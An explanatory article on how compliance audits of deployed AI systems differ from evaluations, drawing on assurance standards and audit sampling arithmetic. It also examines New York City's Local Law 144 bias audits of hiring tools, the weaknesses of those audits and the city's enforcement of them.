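# Auditing deployed AI systems in regulated industries: what proof of compliance requires and how it differs from evaluation

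## What an audit establishes and what an evaluation measures

An audit is an independent, documented check of whether something met stated criteria. It is based on evidence and ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. A familiar example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts, but auditors also examine factories, hospitals and computer systems, and some regulators now want comparable checks on artificial intelligence (AI). An evaluation measures how well a system performs on chosen tasks or data, and anyone can carry it out. In machine learning, it usually happens before release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how developers usually train a model on historical data and then score it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases.

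Audits and evaluations share many techniques, and much writing on AI uses the words interchangeably. The difference matters when somebody has to show a regulator, a court or a customer that a system in daily use followed a rule. A test score only measures performance on the test, while compliance depends on what the system and the people around it did in real cases over a given period, which an outsider can establish only from records.

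### The parts of an audit

Accountants have worked out in most detail what an audit consists of. Their general standard for checking anything other than past financial figures is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2013). Auditors of large online platforms in the EU already work under it. A companion framework, which is still in the board's handbook (IAASB, 2025), explains the concepts without adding requirements. Accountants call a check under ISAE 3000 an "assurance engagement" and keep "audit" for financial statements, but "audit" is the usual word for checks of AI systems.

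An audit involves at least three parties. The responsible party is the organisation that answers for what is being examined. The auditor examines it, and the intended users, who might be a regulator, a board of directors or the public, make decisions based on the result. Under the IAASB's rules, the auditor cannot be the responsible party or an intended user, and the responsible party cannot be the only intended user. The responsible party can hire the auditor, so independence allows payment between them but requires the auditor to follow ethical rules about interests and relationships. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the IAASB's text, requires auditors to turn down work if they have reason to expect a breach of those rules.

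Responsibility for an AI system is often split between the provider that supplies it and the deployer that uses it. A lender that rents a language model from a technology company answers to its regulator for what loan applicants saw, but it is the technology company that knows when the model changed.

An auditor checks against criteria, which can come from a law, a standard, or the organisation's own written procedure. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants lists five properties that make criteria suitable (relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability), and the users must be able to see the criteria. "Treat applicants fairly" would probably fail on reliability because two competent auditors could apply it to the same file and disagree, while a specific instruction such as "Show the applicant this text before the first question" would pass.

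A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows what happens when nobody has settled the criteria. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, meaning people it wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same risk of reoffending in every group. More data would not have resolved the dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that analyses of the same data can conflict in this way whenever the specification is missing.

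The IAASB distinguishes the subject of an audit from the information about it. In an attestation engagement, the organisation makes a claim, for example that every applicant received the disclosure last year, and the auditor tests it. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject itself. In both cases, the report has to identify what it covers, including the date or period. A period is generally harder to cover than a single date because the auditor needs evidence for all of it. The auditor offers no conclusion about whether the process will keep working after the period ends.

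### Evidence

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, describe five ways of gathering evidence under ISAE 3000. Applied to the lender, they look like this:

- **Inspection** is reading records, documents, configurations or samples of code. The auditor opens the stored conversations and looks for the disclosure.
- **Observation** is watching a process while others perform it, such as a compliance officer reviewing flagged conversations.
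- **Inquiry** is asking people who know, usually managers and engineers.
- **Confirmation** is getting corroboration directly from a third party. The model's provider might confirm which version it served to the lender on which dates.
- **Re-performance** is carrying out a step again, independently, and comparing the result with the record.

The IAASB's own list has seven entries, adding recalculation (checking the arithmetic) and analytical procedures (checking for figures that do not fit together). If the loan register shows 20,000 applications and the assistant's records show 19,400 disclosures, the auditor can ask about the difference of 600 before opening any files.

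These methods differ in strength. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of US listed companies, ranks four of them for tests of controls in *AS 2201*. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. The IAASB adds that, as a rule of thumb, evidence is more reliable when it comes from outside the organisation, when the auditor obtains it directly instead of inferring it, and when it was recorded at the time instead of recalled later. It warns that all of these rules have exceptions.

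In an audit of an AI system, most of the evidence will be logs, the time-stamped records the system keeps of its inputs, outputs, actions and versions. Logs are documents made at the time of the events they record, which counts in their favour. But they come from inside the organisation, and the IAASB treats internal evidence as more reliable when the controls over it are effective. Before relying on a log, an auditor therefore has to check whether anyone could edit it, whether it dropped entries when the service was overloaded, and whether an entry reading "disclosure shown" records the screen the customer saw or only an instruction to show it. If it records only the instruction, twenty thousand such entries are no better than one as evidence that customers saw the disclosure.

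Re-performance is the strongest test for an ordinary control, but it is somewhat weaker for generative AI. Rerunning a conversation from last March shows how the assistant's current version responds to that input, but the response may not match what the applicant saw.

### Levels of assurance and kinds of opinion

The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the level of assurance the report is meant to give. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. Limited assurance is lower and rests on less work, though the IAASB still requires it to be meaningful to users. The wording of the conclusion shows which level applies. In a reasonable-assurance report, the auditor gives the opinion that the entity complied with the law "in all material respects". In a limited-assurance report, the auditor states only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise, which readers can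 easily mistake for reasonable assurance.

An error is material if it is large or serious enough to influence the users' decisions, and this threshold is the same at both levels of assurance. The auditor investigates less thoroughly in a limited engagement, but still has to do more work when something seems wrong. In one of the IAASB's examples, the criteria allow an error rate of up to 10% and a test finds 9%. The auditor may need to investigate further because the true rate could well be above 10%.

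A clean conclusion is "unmodified". There are three other kinds, and the choice among them turns on what went wrong and how far it spread:

- A **qualified** conclusion is clean "except for" a matter that is material but contained.
- An **adverse** conclusion means that the auditor had the evidence and found problems both material and pervasive.
- A **disclaimer** means that the auditor could not get enough evidence and gives no conclusion at all.

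When an auditor cannot carry out one procedure, they use another if it would provide the evidence needed. If evidence is still missing but the gap is limited, a qualified conclusion may be enough. Otherwise, the auditor may have to disclaim, which means declining to give a conclusion. This can happen because records are missing, even if the auditor has seen no sign of wrongdoing. Evaluations have no real counterpart to a disclaimer, since a benchmark run produces a score whether or not the test cases resemble the cases that matter.

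Reaching an audit conclusion requires judgement. The IAASB gives the example of an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke the tenth. Whether it complied with the law as a whole depends on how serious the tenth provision is and how it relates to the rest. The auditor has to decide this and document the reasons.

### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors rarely check every outcome directly. Much of their work goes into testing controls, the steps or mechanisms meant to ensure that a requirement is met. They assess each control's design effectiveness (whether it would meet the requirement if it worked as described) and its operating effectiveness (whether it in fact worked throughout the period under audit).

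Auditors usually test a control's design with a walkthrough. The PCAOB describes this as following one transaction from its origin to the final record, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and questioning people at each important step. At the lender, a walkthrough might reveal that the assistant shows the disclosure only when a customer clicks "apply", so customers who follow an email link to the next page never see it. That control is badly designed, because it misses these customers even when it operates as intended.

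Showing that a control operated requires evidence from across the period. Under *ISA 330*, the international standard on how financial auditors respond to assessed risks, the auditor must establish how the control was applied at relevant times, how consistently, and by whom or by what means. For a reasonable-assurance engagement, the IAASB requires this testing when the auditor relies on the controls working or when no other procedure could supply enough evidence. The second condition may well apply to a business that handles thousands of automated conversations a day.

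The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. It also accepts that a control can deviate occasionally and still be effective, because internal control never gives absolute assurance. The law behind the control does not necessarily allow such deviations. If a statutory requirement covers "every applicant", one omission is a breach even if the control that should have prevented it is judged effective.

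In these terms, a pre-release evaluation is mostly evidence about design. It can show that the assistant is able to give the disclosure in the situations the testers thought of. Operation concerns what happened to customers between January and December.

### Audit and evaluation side by side

| | Evaluation | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How well does the system perform? | Did the system, and the organisation running it, meet the requirements? |
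| Yardstick | A metric the evaluator chooses, such as accuracy or a quality score | Criteria fixed outside the test: a law, a standard or a written procedure |
| Object | Usually the model, sometimes the whole product | The system in use, with its people, procedures and records |
| Data | Test cases, often assembled for the purpose | Real cases from the complete population, with documents and interviews |
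| Period covered | The time of the test, for the version tested | A stated date or period, including each version in use |
| Independence | Optional; developers often test their own models | Essential |
| Result | A score, an error rate or a ranking | A written opinion, or a disclaimer where evidence falls short |
| Consequence of failure | More development, a later release or a different model | A modified opinion, and possibly repairs, penalties or loss of permission to operate |

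A system can pass an audit and do poorly in an evaluation, or the reverse. An assistant may explain loans better than most human advisers but omit a mandatory disclosure. Another may show the disclosure every time but give muddled answers about interest rates. If the audit criteria cover only the disclosure, the second assistant receives a clean opinion. That opinion is not an endorsement of the product, because the auditors checked only what the criteria cover.

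Good test results can also mislead because organisations know what the test is. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of engineering for the test. Drawing evidence from real cases reduces the opportunity for this, but organisations can still, for example, tidy their records before the auditor arrives.

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues for auditing the process as well as the product. It compares AI with medicines and nuclear power, where nobody can judge safety from the finished product alone. Tampering with training data, for instance, may leave no visible trace in the final model. The argument seems strong for safety, and for compliance it is close to true by definition. Many rules require a process, such as getting a person's approval, keeping a record or giving notice first, and testing outputs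 cannot establish whether a person approved.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender's AI assistant takes 20,000 loan applications in a year. Before release, reviewers graded test conversations for accuracy and clarity, and 97% passed. A rule requires the assistant to give a fixed disclosure before every application.

The 97% score does not establish compliance. If the reviewers never graded the disclosure, the score does not measure it. If they did, and every failing conversation failed because the disclosure was missing, the same failure rate in real use would mean that 600 applicants did not receive it.

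An auditor would draw a random sample from the population, the complete set of applications in the year, and check each sampled record for the disclosure. A case where the disclosure is missing, late or wrong is a deviation. If the sample contains no deviations, the strength of that evidence depends on how large the sample is.

Let *p* be the true share of applications with a deviation. One randomly chosen case is in order with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such cases are all in order with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the true rate is as bad as *p*. For 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a probability of no more than 5%:

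(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.05 the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 clean cases support the statement that fewer than 5% of applications had a deviation. For *p* = 0.01 it is 298.1, so the statement for 1% needs 299 clean cases, and the one for 0.1% needs 2,995. The required number is approximately 3 divided by *p*.

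These figures hold only if the sample contains no deviations. An auditor who plans from the start to accept one deviation needs 93 cases instead of 59 to support "under 5%", and 473 instead of 299 to support "under 1%". Drawing more cases after an unwelcome result until the figures look acceptable invalidates the calculation.

The 95% describes the sampling method, not the probability that this lender is compliant. If the true omission rate were 5% or higher, a sample of 59 would come out clean at most one time in twenty. A clean sample of 59 is weak evidence against small rates. An assistant that omits the disclosure in 1% of cases, or 200 applicants a year, would still produce a clean sample about 55% of the time.

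An auditor who checks only a sample of the records can't establish that every record complies. The auditor can bound the rate of noncompliance, but someone then has to decide what bound is good enough for this rule. If the disclosure is a fixed text, a program could search all 20,000 records, which would eliminate sampling error. But an automated checker also makes mistakes, which the auditor would have to measure and correct for.

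The arithmetic is the easy part. It depends on four assumptions, and in practice these are where the conclusion is most likely to fail.

The log from which the auditor draws the sample needs to be complete. If conversations in which the assistant crashed are missing from the log, the auditor cannot sample them, and they may be the ones without a disclosure. To check for gaps, the auditor can compare the log with a record that the assistant does not write, such as the register of loan applications.

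*The selection is random.* A sample that the lender picks, or one from a quiet week, supports no statement about the year.

*The auditor can recognise a deviation.* Recognising one is simple when the assistant must use fixed text, but harder when it may paraphrase, because two readers can disagree about whether a paraphrase still meets the rule.

*The system is stable.* A random sample from the whole year bounds the year's average failure rate even if the system changed partway through, but that average can hide a period with a much higher rate. Suppose that applications arrive evenly and that the assistant gave every applicant the disclosure for eleven months, until an update made it skip the disclosure 30% of the time in December. The yearly failure rate is 2.5%, so a sample of 59 has about a 22% chance of containing no failures. The statement "under 5% for the year" would be true, even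 though 30% of December's applicants did not receive the disclosure. To make the same claim about each version, the auditor needs 59 cases from each, and so has to know when the versions changed.

### Why auditors test some automated controls only once

For an ordinary automated control, auditors may test one case rather than 59. A standard example is three-way matching, in which a purchasing system pays an invoice only if it agrees with the order and the delivery record. SAPinsider's trade article *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy* describes testing this control by simulating the step with a case that should pass and one that should fail, then checking whether the system's tolerance limit stops the second.

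The shortcut depends on two premises. The first is that the program does the same thing every time. *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021), guidance from the Australian standard-setter AUASB, lists among the benefits of information technology that it can consistently apply predefined business rules to large volumes of transactions. The second is that nobody has changed the program since the test, or that the auditor would know if they had. IT general controls support this premise by governing who may alter programs and data, and how. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* includes unauthorised changes to systems or programs among the risks to consider. If both premises hold, the test result for one transaction applies to all of them. The PCAOB therefore treats an automated control as generally lower risk where the general controls are effective, and permits "benchmarking", in which the auditor relies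 in later years on an earlier test without repeating it.

A language model undermines both. It commonly picks each next word partly at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. Even with the randomness switched off, customers phrase things in many different ways, and no predefined rule connects each phrasing to a response. One successful test therefore shows only that the disclosure can appear. The assistant may also change, either because the lender's staff edit its instructions or because the provider replaces the underlying model. The lender's change records would show the edit but might not show the replacement. Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which kept its name while moving through several underlying models and new modes of interaction in less than a year.

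It makes more sense to treat such a system as auditors treat a person. Where a company relies on manual controls, the PCAOB tells the auditor to test whether people apply them consistently, which means looking at many cases spread over the period. The lender could also restore the shortcut by having ordinary code display the disclosure and keep the application form locked until it has done so. The disclosure would then no longer depend on the language model, and the auditor could test the lock once, examine the controls over changes to it, and spend the remaining effort elsewhere.

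Solarova and colleagues go further and hold that the techniques of ISAE 3000 are themselves point-in-time checks, suited to static systems such as ledgers and approval workflows, which seems too strong. The IAASB explicitly provides for conclusions about a period, and inspecting a random sample of a year's records works even if the system changed during that year. Assuming a static system causes errors when an auditor takes a shortcut and infers a year of behaviour from a configuration screen or a single run. Solarova and colleagues make a stronger case about the limits of documents, since confirming that a policy exists provides little evidence about a system whose behaviour nobody wrote down in advance.

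Vadlamani and colleagues propose replacing occasional checks with continuous statistical monitoring, which estimates the risk that a deployed system is violating a constraint as data and users change. The reasoning resembles that of the sample-size calculation above. Continuous monitoring would catch the December update far sooner than a yearly sample would. If the deployer runs the monitoring, however, it is a control, and an independent auditor would still have to test whether it worked and whether anyone acted on the alarms.

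### What people call an AI audit

Much of the published work called "AI audit" lacks several of the parts described above. The most systematic count is *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), which screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that covered not just the model but how an AI system's components fit together and into their surroundings. It compared these with what aviation expects of an audit: an independent external auditor, adherence to a standard or certification scheme, and tests of the whole system.

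The selection guaranteed the third, but the results on the other two were poor. Most of the 58 lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. Over half did not specify who the auditor was, so the 75% is best read as a rough figure. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the audits. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the 58 documents assessed 33 qualities, most often technical performance. Some claimed to audit a system but reported only model-level measures such as sensitivity. Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits".

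The finding is limited because nearly two thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one, the searches date from November 2024, and the databases were mainly academic. It describes what researchers call an audit, and commercial or regulatory practice could be better or worse. Davis and colleagues suggest that independence is missing because outsiders often cannot get access to the data, the model or the records, which leaves the audit to the people who built the system. This reason probably applies to commercial and regulatory audits too.

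Manheim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by argument. They argue that AI auditing is too often limited to evaluating models, and that internal audit is insufficient and prone to become "safety-washing", a show of diligence. They consider external audit better, but it needs credible standards, and fixed technical standards go out of date within a year or so. They therefore propose a permanent standards board like the one in accounting. Such a board could keep the rules for auditors current, but it would not by itself give auditors access.

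Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that internal audits still help to improve systems before release and catch compliance problems early, but that organisations rarely share the results and outsiders do not find them credible. They are more worried about the evidence available to auditors. They define auditability as a system's capacity to undergo independent and systematic assessment against set standards, and they count documentation, traceable data and access to logs among its conditions. In AI development they find documentation incomplete and logging inadequate, partly because developers in a fast-moving industry regard record-keeping as slow and optional. If the lender never recorded what its applicants saw, and no other source can fill the gap, an auditor who arrives at the end of the year has to disclaim an opinion, even if the assistant gave the disclosure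 every time.

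## Hiring tools in New York City: an audit that consists of one statistic

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" on job applicants or on staff who are up for promotion. Such a tool might score résumés, rank candidates or recommend whom to interview.

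An employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. If the website does not explain what data the tool collects, where they come from and how long the employer keeps them, a candidate can ask in writing, and the employer has 30 days to answer. Each violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per day.

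The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars people from auditing a tool if they helped to build, distribute or use it, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. Its definition of an auditor includes no required qualification or professional standard. The rule requires the notice to candidates to explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, goes further than the rule when it describes a right to "opt out" of the tool.

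### The impact ratio

What the auditor has to calculate comes down to one statistic, the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is then

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and the tool advances 30 women and 40 men. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.40, so the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 for women and 1 for men.

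Many tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. The auditor then calculates the ratio as before, using scoring rates instead of selection rates. If 45 of 100 women and 55 of 100 men score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82.

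The median is convenient because auditors can use it without knowing how the employer uses the scores, but that also means it can mislead. If the employer in this example interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of women and 16% of men get an interview. The ratio of these interview rates is 0.25, but the published figure is still 0.82. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues make this objection in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and recommend that auditors report disparities along the whole range of scores.

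The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which gives 23 ratios in the rule's examples. Some groups will be very small. One example has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median. Their rate of 75% ties for the highest. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, the top rate would have been 100%, and most other groups' ratios would have fallen by a quarter. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's numbers and justify the exclusion. These four men make up 2.4% of the applicants, so the exception doesn't cover them.

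Local Law 144 sets no ratio at which a tool fails the audit. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is generally evidence of adverse impact, but the city did not adopt it. In the example with 168 applicants, the tool scores people for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The employer might well be breaking anti-discrimination law, but other bodies enforce that, including the city's Commission on Human Rights.

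In the previous section's terms, a New York bias audit is an independent evaluation. The auditor reports a measurement but has no criterion to compare it with, and so has no basis for an opinion. Some auditors give one anyway. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor who declared that tools had "passed" various standards, including tools for which the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

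### Which applicants the figures describe

By default, the auditor must use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use on candidates, which is an advantage over most pre-release tests. But most of those records can come from employers other than the one publishing the audit. A vendor can pool data from several customers, and an employer may rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. DCWP set no minimum for the contribution.

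Pooling can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose an employer's tool advances 10 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.5. The vendor's other customers set a lower threshold and advance 1,960 of 4,900 women and 1,960 of 4,900 men. In the pooled data, the selection rates are 39.4% for women and 39.6% for men, so the employer can post a ratio of 0.99. Gerchick and colleagues report that readers of a posted audit often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

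The auditor may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the rule does not define. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how the auditor obtained it. Of the 44 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, and they could not identify the type in the other 9%. In at least one audit that used test data, the candidates' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will produce ratios close to 1 in any large sample, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

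Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Under the rule, auditors must leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were. The rule sets no limit on that number, and auditors do not have to estimate how much the missing data could change the result. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those without.

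They calculated how far the gaps could shift the results. If *s* of the *n* known members of a group were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the extreme cases are that all *x* belong to this group and either none or all of them were selected:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose that in the first example above, where 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men were selected, another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The selection rate for women could then be anywhere from 30/150 to 80/150. If the men's rate is held at 40%, the impact ratio lies between 0.5 and 1.33, so the reported 0.75 is not very informative. By this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios in the audits that disclosed the number of unknowns could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the extreme case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants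 had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The paper recommends that auditors narrow the range with data they may already have, since the tool scored or selected these applicants too.

### What the ratio leaves out

The rule describes its calculations as a minimum, but an audit that contains nothing else is enough to comply. Such an audit does not measure how well the tool finds people who can do the job. With enough applicants, a tool that picked candidates by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might or might not be measuring a skill that the job requires, and the ratio cannot show which. The required calculations also leave out age, disability and pregnancy.

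A change to the tool makes the audit out of date, but the employer only has to renew it once a year. If the vendor retrains the model a week after the audit, the employer can rely on the old figures for the rest of the year. The published summary must give the date when the employer began using the tool, but it doesn't have to give a version number. Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024 but could not interpret changes in a tool's ratios, because they did not know whether the tool had changed substantially in between.

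Neither the bias auditor nor anyone else has to check that candidates received their notices. An auditor could test emailed notices in the same way as the lender's disclosures, by sampling candidates and comparing the date of each email with the date of the tool's score. An employer that posts the notice on its website could keep dated copies of the page. DLA Piper advises employers to keep such records in case DCWP asks for them.

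The most consequential question the audit omits is whether the law applies at all. Under DCWP's rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. These conditions concern how recruiters behave, so, as Wright and colleagues point out, two employers could use identical models and have different legal obligations because they describe their internal processes differently. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. A bias audit cannot catch a wrong decision, because an employer that thinks it is outside the law will probably not commission one.

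The question has a factual answer, which records could often supply. Suppose an employer says that the tool's score is one of five equally weighted criteria, which is a claim about how the process was designed. If the hiring records show that over a year no candidate who scored below 70 got an interview, however strong they were on the other four criteria, it is doubtful that the process works that way in practice. An auditor would need the scores, the recruiters' other ratings and the outcomes for all candidates, including those who were rejected. With only the written hiring policy, the auditor could confirm little more than what the employer intended.

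### What employers published

Wright and colleagues carried out the main early study of compliance a few months after the law took effect. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

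These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no report online might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, might still be waiting for an auditor, or might have posted the report somewhere the students did not look. The students also could not see notices that employers email to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell a violation from an exemption. They could count the employers that complied but did not know how many the law covered, so they could not calculate a compliance rate. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

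The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8. The tools may treat groups fairly evenly, or employers may publish good results and withhold bad ones. There is some evidence for the second explanation. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search began, and the researchers could not establish why. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold low ratios. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year,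 or $1,500 a day, while a published low ratio could help somebody bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

Gerchick and colleagues built a larger collection, gathering every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one type of job. Several of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring, but others can check the counts because the team published its data and code.

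In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's nine out of 386, because it counts audits rather than ratios. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits. The two studies also used different samples. All the low ratios in the later study involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

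Many of the reports had faults that a reader can find without access to the tool. The date of first use, which the law requires employers to publish, was missing from 86% of the audits. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1 because the highest rate is always the denominator, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to check later what they had published on a given date.

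Some employers' reports also contained results identical to those of other employers. All of these duplicates were in audits by one firm, DCI Consulting Group. Gerchick and colleagues could not always establish why the results matched, though pooled data would explain it.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the enforcing agency

Outside researchers can read what employers post, but only DCWP can act on it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. It has more features of an audit than anything the law requires of employers. The examiners were independent of the agency, covered a stated period, and tested whether its controls worked instead of relying on its description of them. They concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

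DLA Piper summarises the findings. Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. To test this process, the Comptroller's auditors called 311, the city's general hotline, and posed as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. In 75% of the calls, the complaint went to the wrong place and never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the online instructions did not explain how to file one.

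This undermines an argument the agency had made in its defence. In June 2025 the commissioner at the time told the City Council that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints about the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). A low number of complaints is evidence of compliance only if people can recognise a violation and their complaints reach the agency. Candidates often cannot know that a tool scored them, especially if the employer sent no notice, and the test calls showed that most complaints made by phone would probably not have reached DCWP. The Comptroller's auditors criticised DCWP for never examining why the number was so low.

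Mayuga also told the Council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and took an "education-first approach". These constraints were real, but the second part of the Comptroller's audit concerned work that needed little money. DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. This was re-performance, the strongest test described in the previous section, and it worked because the Comptroller's auditors could apply the same written rules to the same documents as DCWP.

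DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller attributed the difference to procedure. DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it. It also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which could have supplied the technical knowledge DCWP lacked.

The 17 potential violations do not give a rate of noncompliance. No court or tribunal has confirmed them, and one company may account for several. More importantly, the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits, so all of them had at least tried to comply. The sample could not include employers that wrongly decided the law did not apply to them, or that paid for an audit and hid it. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the agency before they use a tool. A register would give auditors a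 list to sample from and stop employers from quietly replacing old reports, but employers that consider themselves exempt would presumably not register either.

Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's auditors read it as allowing proactive enforcement, which they said the agency rarely used. They pointed to leads DCWP could have followed, such as federal discrimination cases that named employers or vendors of hiring tools. They also found that DCWP had rarely taken enforcement action and had not checked afterwards whether employers fixed the problem.

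DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Its failure to see any is weak evidence of compliance, because most test calls were misdirected and its reviewers had missed most of the problems in the material they checked. According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints from start to finish, train staff, consult the technology office, monitor the yearly audit requirement, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research the low number of complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

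### Enforcement in 2026

The requirements for employers have not changed since then. In July 2026, DCWP's entry for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still gave its effective date as 5 July 2023 and showed no amendment. In August, the agency's public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explained how to report an employer but listed no enforcement action. The Council also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees but does not change the audit.

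The agency itself has changed more. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October 2026 the labour newspaper The Chief reported in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. More staff should make it easier to review the audits that employers publish. To reach employers that have declared themselves exempt, DCWP would have to ask for records of how recruiters used the scores. According to WilmerHale, the commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the agency may be able to get those records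 if the employers kept any.

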